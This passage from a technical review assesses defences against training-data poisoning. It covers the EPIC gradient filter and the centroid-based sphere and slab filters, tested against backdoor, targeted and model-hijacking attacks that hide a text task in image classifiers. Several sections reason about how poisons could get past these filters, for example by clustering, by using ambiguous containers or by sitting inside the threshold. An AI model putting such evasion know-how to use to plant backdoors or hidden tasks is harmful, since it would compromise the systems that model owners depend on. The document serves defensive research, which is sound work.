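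The stricter versions had longer warm-ups of 10, 20 and 30 epochs. When training from scratch, EPIC looked for isolated examples every 10 epochs in runs of 200 epochs and every 2 epochs in runs of 40. In transfer learning, it looked after every epoch. When Yang and colleagues used Gradient Matching to attack a model trained from scratch, most of the effective poisons were isolated by epoch 10. In their Bullseye Polytope attack on transfer learning, most were isolated after one epoch.

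The filter adds little to the running time because training is faster with fewer examples. A 200-epoch run on one graphics processor took 78 minutes without any defence. With EPIC, it took from 88 minutes for the strictest version to 110 minutes for the slowest.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the training loss of a model that uses EPIC. Let L be the training loss, η the learning rate and t the number of steps. Let ρ be the largest change in the length of the gradient that results from dropping examples, and g the greatest length that the full gradient can have. Then

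L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L(θ₀) + (2ρg − ρ²) / 2μ

The theorem assumes the PL* condition, which requires that ½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ) for some positive number μ. This rules out points where the gradient is zero but the loss is still high, so training can't get stuck at a poor solution. The proof also needs the gradient to change smoothly and have a limited length. Yang and colleagues think these conditions are likely to hold after the first few epochs, when the loss surface becomes nearly convex, and EPIC doesn't drop anything before then. The theorem covers plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, but the experiments used small random batches and lowered the rate twice during training.

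For example, if the starting loss is 1 and η = 0.1, μ = 0.5, g = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the first term shrinks to 0.006 after 100 steps, while the second stays at 0.19. Without filtering, ρ would be 0 and the second term would disappear. Under the theorem, therefore, training with EPIC reduces the loss at the same rate as ordinary training, but possibly to a slightly higher level.

None of this shows that EPIC removes poisons. Yang and colleagues define L over all the training examples, clean and poisoned, so the theorem implies that the filtered model will still fit the poisoned dataset fairly well. The bound is tightest when EPIC drops nothing. Experiments are needed to test whether the examples it drops are the harmful ones.

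The definition of ρ also ignores the gradient's direction. If dropping examples reversed the direction but kept the length, ρ would be 0 and the theorem would imply that the loss falls, when it would actually rise. The result therefore also requires the direction to stay about the same. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that it does, at least in their CIFAR-10 test, where the gradient of the examples that EPIC kept was much closer to the full gradient than that of a random subset of the same size.

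### Results from EPIC's developers

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on CIFAR-10 against four attacks, each of which altered 1% of the training images. Like transfer learning, fine-tuning (last row) starts from a pretrained network, but it lets all the layers change.

| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
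| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | From scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

EPIC nearly eliminated the targeted attacks, but the backdoor still worked on more than 10% of triggered images. Accuracy fell by 4.7 and 6.1 percentage points when the model trained from scratch, and rose very slightly when it started from a pretrained network. A pretrained network has already learned useful features from other data, so losing some training examples probably matters less.

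The Gradient Matching result and the transfer-learning result for Bullseye Polytope each come from 100 poisoned datasets, and the other rows come from 20 each. An attack with a true success rate of 10% could plausibly fail all 20 times, so the zeros in the table are less exact than they look.

EPIC also worked against a stronger version of Gradient Matching that could change colour values by up to 16. Over 20 datasets, this attack succeeded 90% of the time with no defence, 10% with EPIC-0.1 and never with EPIC-0.2. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, EPIC-0.2 cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to zero, though the test covered only ten datasets.

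The threat model allows the attacker to know about EPIC, but these were existing attacks that nobody had adapted to evade it. To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons that cluster together. Yang and colleagues argue that this is difficult because forcing the poisons' gradients to follow similar paths throughout training would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack. Starting from similar photographs doesn't produce similar gradients either. They leave open whether an attacker could search for starting photographs that lead to clusters.

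### Later tests

The same three researchers soon tested EPIC again, as a baseline for a new defence that adds noise to training images. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), they ran Sleeper Agent on 24 poisoned datasets for 40 epochs each. The backdoor worked on 83.48% of triggered images with no defence, about 36% with EPIC-0.1 and 9.10% with the stricter EPIC-0.2. The EPIC-0.2 result is close to the original one, but EPIC-0.2 lowered accuracy from 91.56% to 86.21%.

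In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a less favourable test of EPIC. They used the same 100 public Gradient Matching datasets and type of network, ResNet-18, as Yang and colleagues. They also tried Narcissus, a backdoor attack that spreads a faint trigger over each whole poisoned image and leaves the labels correct. They ran it once for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 500 poisoned images each time.

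| Defence | Gradient Matching (Yang and colleagues) | Gradient Matching (Bhat and colleagues) | Narcissus, average of ten classes | Narcissus, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% | 43.95% | 93.59% |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.3% | 34% | 30.18% | 81.50% |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.0% | 21% | 32.50% | 84.39% |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0.7% | 10% | 27.31% | 84.71% |

The undefended attacks were about equally successful in the two studies, but EPIC stopped far fewer of them in the retest. A milder setting can't fully explain the gap, because each version of EPIC also reduced accuracy more in the retest than in the original experiments. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, because the attacks had an average success rate of 10.58% when Bhat and colleagues repeated the test of the strictest version with three random seeds.

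The researchers who tested EPIC had a competing defence to promote, which changes images instead of dropping them, so they had less reason to tune EPIC carefully. They followed earlier studies' training settings as closely as they could, with some modifications. A series of shorter, 80-epoch runs suggests that EPIC is sensitive to these settings. EPIC-0.3 should have been the strictest version, but Gradient Matching succeeded 44% of the time against it, compared with 47% when there was no defence. EPIC-0.3 also had the highest accuracy of the three versions, at 92.46%, so it may have dropped very little in those runs.

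Narcissus's success rate varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points. In the worst case, EPIC left a backdoor that worked more than 80% of the time. EPIC did no better on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, where the average success rate fell from 62.06% to 49.50% but the rate for the worst class rose from 90.79% to 91.35%.

Results with pretrained networks also differed from the original ones. Bhat and colleagues fine-tuned a network on only 500 images, 50 of them poisoned by Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded 46% of the time without a defence and between 42% and 50% with EPIC, depending on the version. When they trained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, with 1% poison, the strictest version reduced the attack's success from 98% to 63%. The datasets differ, so these figures are hard to compare with the near-perfect ones that Yang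 and colleagues reported, but they show that EPIC's success against Bullseye Polytope does not carry over to every setting.

Results on other networks were mixed. With DenseNet121, a network with many connections between its layers, EPIC-0.3 cut the success rate of Gradient Matching from 14% to 4%, but that of Narcissus only from 46.52% to 32.60%. With MobileNetV2, EPIC-0.1 seemed to make the model more vulnerable, as Gradient Matching's success rate rose from 20% to 37.5%. With a network designed to train in ten epochs, EPIC cut Narcissus's success rate from 76.39% to 10.58%, but the model's accuracy on clean images was only 24.88%, so it had hardly learned its original task.

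*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) also uses EPIC as a baseline. Attacks succeed against EPIC between 10% and 42% of the time, and its accuracy falls as low as 81.95%. Bhat and colleagues published the same three numbers, so these were probably copied and are not a second confirmation.

### Rare examples that look like poison

An isolated example may be unusual rather than poisoned. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues tested EPIC on datasets that contain small groups of uncommon but correctly labelled images. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. Its rarest group is water birds photographed on land. In a sample of celebrity photographs from CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men.

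EPIC removed nearly all the poisons, but it also removed images from the rarest group at a similar rate. It dropped far fewer images from the common groups. To measure the damage, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared ordinary EPIC with a version that could not drop rare images. On CelebA, the lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5% with ordinary EPIC and 54.8% with the modified version. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the difference.

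The tests provide less evidence about how well EPIC stops attacks. After filtering, a backdoor with wrong labels worked on only 0.1% of images. But it worked on no more than 0.5% in a separate test that kept the poisons in the training set at their normal weight, so EPIC had little to prevent. Gradient Matching succeeded 13.3% of the time after filtering, which is two successes in 15, with five target images in each of three runs.

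### When poison is plentiful

Nearly all of these experiments with models trained from scratch used a poisoning rate of 1% or less. Bhat and colleagues also ran Narcissus at 10%, which is close to the 9% that Zhang and colleagues used to hide text tasks in CIFAR-10. At 10%, the attacker puts the trigger on every training image in one class, so the class has no clean majority from which a poison could be isolated. The backdoor worked on 96.27% of triggered images without a defence, and on 98.63%, 96.65% and 93.54% with the three versions of EPIC, from mildest to strictest. The results might differ for a hijacking attack at the same rate, since it needs neither a shared trigger nor a single class.

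## EPIC tested against a hidden second task

Zhang and colleagues seem to have run the only published test of EPIC on model hijacking, using their own attack. They hid Yelp reviews in ResNet18 classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and applied EPIC during training. The attack success rate fell, but they found the attack "still effective in most cases".

Zhang and colleagues show the scores only in a bar chart and don't name the cases where the attack stopped working. Without a defence, the hijacked classifiers rated 65% to 68% of the disguised reviews correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. An attack that had lost a few points would count as "still effective", and one that had lost most of its gain over guessing might too, since they think even an inaccurate second task can get the owner blamed. They report no EPIC test on the Sogou news task, where the undefended attack scored about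 94%.

### Missing settings and missing repeats

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many medoids EPIC picked, how long the warm-up lasted or how often EPIC dropped examples. In the retest by Bhat and colleagues, Gradient Matching's success rate fell from 34% with the mildest version of EPIC to 10% with the strictest. Yang and colleagues never tried EPIC on MNIST or STL-10, so their paper gives no settings for two of the three datasets.

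Other researchers have had to choose their own settings for EPIC. *HINT* (2023) compares a competing defence with EPIC-0.1. On CIFAR-10, it uses 80 epochs of training, with a warm-up of 10 epochs and a round of dropping every 4. On MNIST, it uses 30 epochs, with a warm-up of 5 and a round every 2. A hijacking test with a longer warm-up or fewer rounds would have given EPIC less chance to work.

Zhang and colleagues also do not state in the text how many examples EPIC dropped. EPIC may have failed to find most of the camouflaged samples, or it may have removed most of them and still left enough to teach the second task. An owner would look for another filter in the first case and make EPIC stricter in the second.

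As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published another test of EPIC, or of a filter derived from it, on hijacking. Shi and colleagues tried two other defences: STRIP, which screens queries, and DP-SGD, a training method that limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise, so that no single example can change the model much. With DP-SGD, accuracy on both tasks collapsed under strict limits and recovered together under loose ones.

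If hijacking depended on a few examples with unusually large gradients, DP-SGD should have hurt the second task more than the original one. It did not, but this is weak evidence about Zhang and colleagues' attack. In Shi and colleagues' dataset, the model learns both tasks from the same images, so DP-SGD could hardly have hurt one much more than the other.

### How much of each class is poison

EPIC compares each example only with others that have the same label, so the makeup of each class matters more than the overall poisoning rate. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, five classes of the original task each received 1,000 camouflaged samples, and the other five received none.

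The last two columns of the table give estimates of how finely EPIC-0.1 would divide each class in its first round. Yang and colleagues' pseudocode gives every class the same number of medoids, whatever its size. The poisoned STL-10 training set has 10,000 examples, so EPIC-0.1 would pick 1,000 medoids, or 100 per class.

| Original task | Clean images per class | Poisons per affected class | Poison share of affected class | Examples per medoid, affected class | Examples per medoid, other classes |
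|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 6,000 | 1,000 | 14% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17% | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| STL-10 | 500 | 1,000 | 67% | 15 | 5 |

Clean images still make up most of every class in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they are the minority in the affected STL-10 classes, where a clean photograph could easily be the isolated example. If every class gets the same number of medoids, EPIC would also divide the untouched STL-10 classes three times as finely as the poisoned ones. Finer division tends to leave more examples alone with their medoid, so EPIC might drop clean photographs from the untouched classes while keeping many poisons. Scaling the number of medoids to the size of the class would avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their implementation did so.

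If the balance within a class decides the outcome, EPIC should have done worst on STL-10, but Zhang and colleagues do not single out any of the three datasets in their text.

### Where hijacking departs from EPIC's assumptions

Weak settings may fully explain EPIC's poor result against hijacking, since it has also performed poorly in some tests against the attacks it was designed for. But the way the filter and the attack work also gives reasons to expect trouble with hijacking in particular. No experiment has tested these inferences directly.

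Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change each image only slightly, which is why so few poisons become effective when the victim trains a model from scratch. The Blender has no fixed limit on the size of changes. Its visual loss penalises differences from the container, but the attacker can accept more visible noise to get a stronger signal. However, larger changes alone don't seem to defeat EPIC. Gradient Matching never succeeded against EPIC-0.2 when Yang and colleagues doubled the limit from 8 to 16. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) allowed changes of between 10 and 30, and EPIC still stopped every attack, although it greatly reduced accuracy.

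EPIC's developers also assume a single target, whose gradient the poisons have to imitate. A hijacker has no such target. Write s for a camouflaged sample made from a review with rating r, and m(r) for the class that stands for that rating. The training gradient is then

∇L(θ) = Σ ∇ℓ(x, y, θ) + Σ ∇ℓ(s, m(r), θ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example, the first sum covers the clean images and the second covers the camouflaged samples. The second sum is the gradient of the hijacking task itself. Each sample teaches that task directly, in the same way that a photograph of a horse teaches the model about horses. There is no need for a few exceptional poisons that happen to match a distant gradient, and so probably no small set whose removal would end the attack.

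Targeting many inputs does not by itself get an attack past EPIC. A backdoor has to work on any image with the trigger, and EPIC still greatly weakened one, Sleeper Agent, in Yang and colleagues' own test. But a backdoor only has to produce the same answer for all those images. Li and colleagues argue that hijacking is harder than planting a backdoor because the model has to carry out an entirely different task. That might make the second task easier to disrupt by removing examples, even if the examples are harder to find.

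The assumption about labels should help the defender. Targeted poisons keep their correct labels, so at first their gradients resemble those of their class, but only about one in ten camouflaged samples has a label that matches its container. Once a model has learned to recognise birds, a photograph of a bird labelled "airplane" will produce a large gradient, which should set it apart from real airplanes.

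It does not necessarily set the sample apart from other camouflaged samples. Each of the 100 containers appears about 50 times in the training set, or about ten times under each of the five labels, so a typical camouflaged sample has about nine near-copies in its own class. Yang and colleagues explain the isolation of effective poisons partly by each one starting from a different photograph, but here many samples start from the same one.

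### How a group of poisons could survive

In this example, the model has only three classes, and "airplane" stands for one star. The probabilities below are invented, and each slope is how fast the loss changes with one class score. EPIC's shortcut for comparing gradients depends only on these slopes and on weights that all examples share.

| Example labelled "airplane" | Airplane | Bird | Dog | Slopes |
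|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real airplane | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) |
| One-star review in a bird photograph, early in training | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) |
| One-star review in a dog photograph, early in training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Either review, once the model has learned the second task | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) |

Early in training, the camouflaged samples are about 1.1 away from the real airplanes, and samples in bird photographs are about 1.0 away from samples in dog photographs. But with 1,000 one-star reviews and containers from ten classes, roughly 100 samples would be in bird photographs, all near the same point. EPIC would choose a medoid there because the group is far from everything else, and it would keep the whole group because the medoid represents many samples. EPIC would normally drop a single real bird photograph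 mislabelled "airplane" because it is isolated, but in this dataset the poisons would be close to it.

Later, the model learns that the hidden signal for one star means "airplane". It then gives the camouflaged samples the same probabilities as real airplanes, so EPIC can no longer tell them apart, even if their features still differ greatly. The camouflaged samples could therefore survive filtering, at first in a group of their own and later among clean images.

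EPIC would still catch some poisoned examples. Each review adds its own noise to the container, so the groups have some spread, and a stricter version of EPIC divides them more finely. With 30% of the data as medoids, a poisoned CIFAR-10 class would have fewer than four examples per medoid, so even a set of ten near-copies could be split up. EPIC would also have longer to remove reviews that the model learns slowly. These may often be the ambiguous ones, since a language model trained on the full Yelp dataset reached only 69% accuracy, and losing them might not hurt the attack much. These effects are consistent with EPIC weakening the attack without ending it, but a mild setting would produce the same result.

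The warm-up is a separate problem, because EPIC drops nothing during the first 10 to 30 epochs and a hijacked model might learn much of its second task in that time. If EPIC then removed the camouflaged samples, further training on clean images might erase what the model had learned from them. Honest updates seem to have had this effect in Li and colleagues' comparison with poisoning attacks. If the attack were still strong at the end of a long run, that would therefore suggest that many of the camouflaged samples had stayed in the training set.

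Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent include cropped and flipped copies of the images when they craft the poison, so that the attack still works if the victim takes the common precaution of cropping and flipping the training data. Yang and colleagues recognised that an attacker could also adapt to EPIC by making clusters of effective poisons, but expected this to take a lot of resources.

A hijacker's samples may form such clusters without anyone steering their gradients, because thousands of them train the model to give the same few answers and many share a container. Zhang and colleagues did not design their attack to evade EPIC, so if clusters did protect the samples, this was a side effect of hiding a task with only five labels. Yang and colleagues criticise older filters on similar grounds, because attackers can defeat them by placing poisons near one another in feature space. EPIC compares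 gradients instead, but it is still vulnerable to grouped poisons.

### Isolation or sheer numbers

The hijacking attack also uses ten times as many poisons as the 500 in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but their transfer-learning results count against the explanation that EPIC simply had too many to remove. When the victim trained only the last layer, about 90% of the 500 poisons were effective. That is around 450 in a class of 5,000, or 9% of the class, yet EPIC stopped nearly every Bullseye Polytope attack. Most of the effective poisons were isolated after one epoch despite their number.

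De Gaspari and colleagues trained the last layer on only 50 clean images per class and poisoned 14% of the dataset. All the poisons had the label "ship". If the 14% refers to the whole fine-tuning set, there were at least 70 poisons and no more than 50 clean ships, so poisons were the majority in that class, as in STL-10. The team tested only attacks that worked without a defence, and none worked against any version of EPIC.

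| Version of EPIC | Attack success rate | Accuracy with EPIC | Accuracy after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-0.1 | 0% | 70.3–73.9% | 89.45% |
| EPIC-0.2 | 0% | 69.7–72.4% | 89.45% |
| EPIC-0.3 | 0% | 15.7–32.8% | 89.45% |

The accuracy figures make this result less impressive. With so few images, EPIC may have stopped the attacks by discarding much of the dataset, including clean images, rather than by finding the poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the data. Yang and colleagues had trained the last layer on all of CIFAR-10, the same images from which the pretrained network had learned its features. Bhat and colleagues also used only 500 images, though they fine-tuned the network, and EPIC had little effect on Bullseye Polytope. A majority of poisons does not always defeat EPIC, but neither study shows that EPIC can identify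 the poisons when they are the majority.

The cluster explanation has more trouble accounting for a result from Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues. Their backdoor put the same white square in the same corner of every poisoned image and gave all the images the same wrong label. Such images should be ideal for forming a cluster, and the CelebA sample contained about 160 of them when 1% of the data was poisoned, but EPIC still removed nearly all of them.

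The likely difference is that the model hadn't learned the trigger. With the poisons at their normal weight, the backdoor worked on at most 0.5% of images. Each poison acted as an ordinary mislabelled picture in training, and mislabelled faces can differ in many ways. In a separate experiment without EPIC, on the full CelebA dataset, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used a training method that repeats hard examples 50 times. This gave the poisons enough weight to teach the model the trigger, and the backdoor then worked on 97.7% of images.

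Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues classify EPIC as a defence based on the assumption that poisons are hard to learn, which they argue is realistic when an attacker can add only a few examples. A hijacker adds thousands, and these samples are evidently learnable, since the undefended model comes within four points of the language model's score on the reviews. Shared features and a shared label may protect poisons only once the model starts using those features. That would also fit Bhat and colleagues' test with 10% poison, in which a backdoor with a shared trigger still worked more than 93% of the time against every version of EPIC.

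The same experiments suggest that group size may matter. Waterbirds has two uncommon groups of clean images. Water birds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and land birds on water 3.8%, but each is about 5% of its own class. EPIC dropped the smaller group at about the same rate as the poisons and the larger group less often. Images in a larger group may be easier to learn and have more neighbours. But if EPIC gave both classes the same number of medoids, as in the pseudocode, its water bird clusters were on average about a third the size of its land bird clusters, which could also explain the difference.

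EPIC also did poorly at high poisoning rates in the *HINT* experiments, which mixed poisons from four attacks, one of which adds the same noise pattern to every poisoned image in a class. When less than 40% of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, EPIC and two other defences left the model more than 1.5 points less accurate than no defence. Because all four attacks aim to lower overall accuracy, the owner would have done better without EPIC. The result doesn't show which examples EPIC dropped.

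Isolation is also an unreliable sign of poison in other settings. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of filters for data that combines several types of input, tested whether successful poisons have unusually few close neighbours. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean examples, this measure caught at most 7% of the poisons, compared with 5% for random flagging. De Gaspari and colleagues found that Gradient Matching poisons tend to cluster in statistics taken from several layers of a pretrained network. The same kind of poison can therefore be isolated in the gradients EPIC uses but clustered in another representation.

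Shi and colleagues come closest to observing hijacking samples inside a victim model. They plotted features from the model's second-to-last layer for a hijacked dataset and a clean one of the same kind. The two sets mixed and formed no distinct clusters. If camouflaged reviews behaved the same way, they would sit among clean images, and EPIC would keep them even if they formed no cluster of their own. But the plot shows features, not gradients, and the images came from a different attack, which compresses a whole dataset into a few synthetic images.

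### The measurement that would settle it

Yang and colleagues have already made the necessary measurement for the attacks they studied. At several points in training, they recorded how many examples each medoid represented and compared clean images with poisons. For Gradient Matching, they did this at epochs 10, 20 and 80 and found that clean examples formed larger groups as training went on.

The same count for camouflaged samples would show why the attack survived EPIC. If most of them were grouped mainly with other camouflaged samples, the cluster explanation would be right. If most were grouped with clean images, the model would already have learned to treat them as ordinary members of the class. If most were alone, EPIC would have removed them, and the attack must have survived because the remaining ones were enough or because the model had learned the second task during the warm-up.

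A variant of the attack could separate these causes further. Giving every review its own container would remove the near-copies, and choosing containers that match the assigned labels would remove the wrong labels. If EPIC worked much better without the near-copies, it would mean that reusing 100 containers had protected the poison, and an attacker could easily restore that protection. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have both released their code, so the experiment would need little more than a few training runs.

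## Filtering by distance from the class centre

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler filter on their attack, using an idea from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). Before training, the defender averages the examples in each class to find its centre, then drops any example too far from the centre of its labelled class. The filter worked much better than EPIC and reduced performance on the hijacking task almost to chance, but it also reduced utility by around 15% on average and needed clean data.

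### The sphere and the slab

Write x for an example, as a list of pixel values or features. Write μ for the centre of the class on its label and, in a task with two classes, ν for the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps the example if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

where the bars denote Euclidean distance. The slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ) · (μ − ν)| ≤ s

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The slab filter uses it to measure only how far x lies from μ along the line between the two centres. The defender sets the thresholds r and s, for example to drop 30% of the data.

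Suppose cats have their centre at (0, 0) and dogs at (4, 0), with r = 3.5 and s = 8. The table shows four invented examples, all labelled "cat".

| Example | Distance from cat centre | Slab score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 4 | Kept |
| (0, 3) | 3.0 | 0 | Kept |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 12 | Slab filter drops it |
| (0, 5) | 5.0 | 0 | Sphere filter drops it |

The example at (3, 0) is probably a mislabelled dog. The sphere filter misses it because it is no further from the cat centre than the harmless example at (0, 3). The slab filter misses the example at (0, 5), which is odd in a way unrelated to the difference between cats and dogs.

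### What the certificate bounds

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a guarantee against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Their certificate is an approximate upper limit on the test loss that any attacker can cause by adding a given number of poisons to a given dataset. Let ε be the number of poisons per clean example. For any model θ,

worst-case loss ≤ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example the filter would keep)

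This limit holds because the defender's trained model fits the clean data and the surviving poisons together at least as well as θ does, and its loss on the clean data can't exceed the total because losses are never negative. If some θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter would keep, then with 30 poisons per 100 clean examples the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. An algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest limit and also produces an attack that often comes close to that limit.

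The certificate rests on the assumptions that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data and that dropping unusual clean examples does not change the model much. The loss must also be convex, which excludes neural networks, so Steinhardt and colleagues used linear classifiers. They combined the two filters and tested them on images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7), photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish) and film reviews (IMDB).

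| Dataset | Poisons per 100 clean examples | Error without poison | Error with true centres | Error with poisoned centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30 | 1% | At most 4% (certified limit 7%) | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30 | 1% | At most 4% (certified limit 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB | 3 | 12% | 23% | Not reported |

Thirty poisons per 100 clean examples is a poisoning rate of 23%, so the filter protected the image datasets well as long as it used the true centres. On IMDB, it failed even with true centres and a rate of 3%. Each IMDB review is a list of 89,527 word counts, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Because of these irrelevant words, an attacker can move a poison in many directions without crossing the threshold.

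The certificate bounds the loss on the original task, which a hijacker tries to keep low anyway. A hijacked model could therefore satisfy a strict certificate and still rate disguised reviews for the attacker.

### When the poison moves the centre

A defender without clean data has to compute the centres from the poisoned training set. In the example above, suppose there are 100 clean cats and the attacker adds 30 examples at (3, 3.3), all labelled "cat". Relative to the true centre, their distance is 4.5 and their slab score is 12, so both filters would drop them. But the added examples pull the computed cat centre to about (0.7, 0.8). Relative to that centre, their distance is 3.4 and their slab score is 5.7, so both filters keep them.

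Steinhardt and colleagues' attack on MNIST-1-7 worked this way. The poisons shifted a centre, which turned the line between the two centres, so they could sit far outside the region that the slab filter would originally have accepted. The certificate is also harder to compute in this case because the accepted region depends on the whole set of poisons. The proof that the best attack comes close to the limit no longer applies either. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with at most five poisons per 100 clean examples.

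Zhang and colleagues' hijacking attack uses far more poison than that. In an affected CIFAR-10 class, the computed centre would lie one sixth of the way from the clean centre to the centre of the poisons. In STL-10, where poisons outnumber photographs, it would lie two thirds of the way. A filter that used this centre might drop real photographs and keep the poisons, even though the attacker had not tried to move the centre.

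### The test on hidden text tasks

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the centres from a clean dataset. They tested the filter on both of their text tasks, Yelp and Sogou, and on all three image classifiers. They describe only a distance from the centre, so they seem to have used the sphere filter without the slab filter, which needs adapting when there are more than two classes.

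The attack success rate fell almost to chance in all six combinations of tasks. For Sogou news, it fell from about 94% to around 20%. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores for each dataset but state only the average loss of utility in the text. If CIFAR-10 lost the average amount, its accuracy would have dropped from 93% to about 78%.

This is the strongest published result for a training-data filter against hijacking. The filter must have removed most of the camouflaged samples while leaving enough clean images for the model to learn its original task fairly well, so it wasn't dropping data at random. The result is also in tension with the paper's earlier remark that the small visual flaws in the samples do not make them easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite their defence tests in support of that remark, but in those tests this filter evidently did detect the samples, whether through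 the flaws or something else.

Zhang and colleagues don't state the threshold, the amount of clean data, the share of examples dropped, or whether they measured distance in pixels or in features. They call the two-encoder version of the attack "more robust", apparently meaning that utility fell less. That would be odd if the centres and the threshold were fixed, because the filter would then drop the same clean images whichever encoder had made the poison. The threshold may have depended on the poisoned data, or the difference may come from chance or from poisons that survived the filter.

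### Close in pixels, far in features

A camouflaged sample can look almost the same as its container and still have very different features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values. If the Blender changes each of them by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample is only about 0.55 away from its container in Euclidean distance (0.01 × √3,072). But a feature that adds up all the values with weights of +1 and −1 would move by 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31, if the signs of the changes matched the weights. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.55. Real features are more complicated, but small coordinated changes can add up in a similar way, and the Blender's training encourages such changes.

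The mismatched labels may matter even more. A network trained on clean data might not react to a hidden review, but it would still place a truck labelled "bird" far from the centre of the bird class. Since most of the poisoned samples carry a wrong label, the filter could have stopped the attack mainly by finding mislabelled photographs.

If so, an attacker might get past the filter by using the ambiguous containers that Zhang and colleagues suggest, which are photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong. Such photographs probably lie near the centre of the wrong class in the classifier's feature space, so a sample labelled with that class could pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing any filter on these containers.

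Distance from a centre also combines all the features into one number, which can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a network has 512 features, and within a class each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean image is then √512, or 22.6, from the centre. If the hidden text moves one feature by 5, the typical distance rises only to √537, or 23.2, although the change would be obvious to anyone checking that feature. Removing every image farther than 23.2 from the centre would catch about half of these poisoned images and discard about 22% of the clean ones. If the text moved the feature by 15, the typical distance would be 27.1, and a radius could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

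The large fall in utility suggests that Zhang and colleagues' samples overlapped with clean images, or that they set the radius smaller than necessary. Shrinking the radius removes the least typical clean images first, such as a horse seen from the front or an aeroplane inside a hangar. The test set still contains such images, but the model has trained on few of them.

### Poison that stays inside the threshold

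The Blender was not designed to evade filters, so it is a weak test of them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), who had proposed the sphere and slab filters a year earlier, made the same point about attacks that ignore filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They found that existing attacks failed against common filters, then built three new attacks designed to evade them. Adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of the IMDB classifier from 12% to 29%. They tested five filters, including distance from the class centre, the slab filter and distance from the nearest neighbours, and each filter removed 5% of every class.

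Poisoned examples need not look unusual. An attacker who knows a filter's approximate limit can look for harmful examples that fall within it, or group the poisoned examples together to get past a filter that detects isolated points.

Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew a lot, including the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. Their attacks were on linear classifiers and aimed to reduce general accuracy. A hijacker's samples have to teach the model a whole second task while staying near the centre of the class they are labelled as. That might be harder than causing errors, but the calculation with 512 features suggests that there is plenty of room for a signal inside the radius. No published experiment seems to have tested a hijacking attack adapted to this filter, so the hidden task's collapse to guessing applies only to an attacker who doesn't expect the filter.

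*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls both the sphere and the slab filter not viable because they failed on IMDB. That is too strong for images, since the same filters protected MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish when the class centres were right. More recent work doubts filtering more broadly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported an attack that survived 11 defences acting on the training data. They argue that filtering out the poison is impossible even for a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed it.

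### Trusted data and better features

One response is to compute the centres from data the attacker can't alter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes the defender has such a dataset, so the attacker may know the filter's rule but cannot change it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the class centres and the threshold, the attacker cannot produce some of the models they might want, however many poisoned examples they add.

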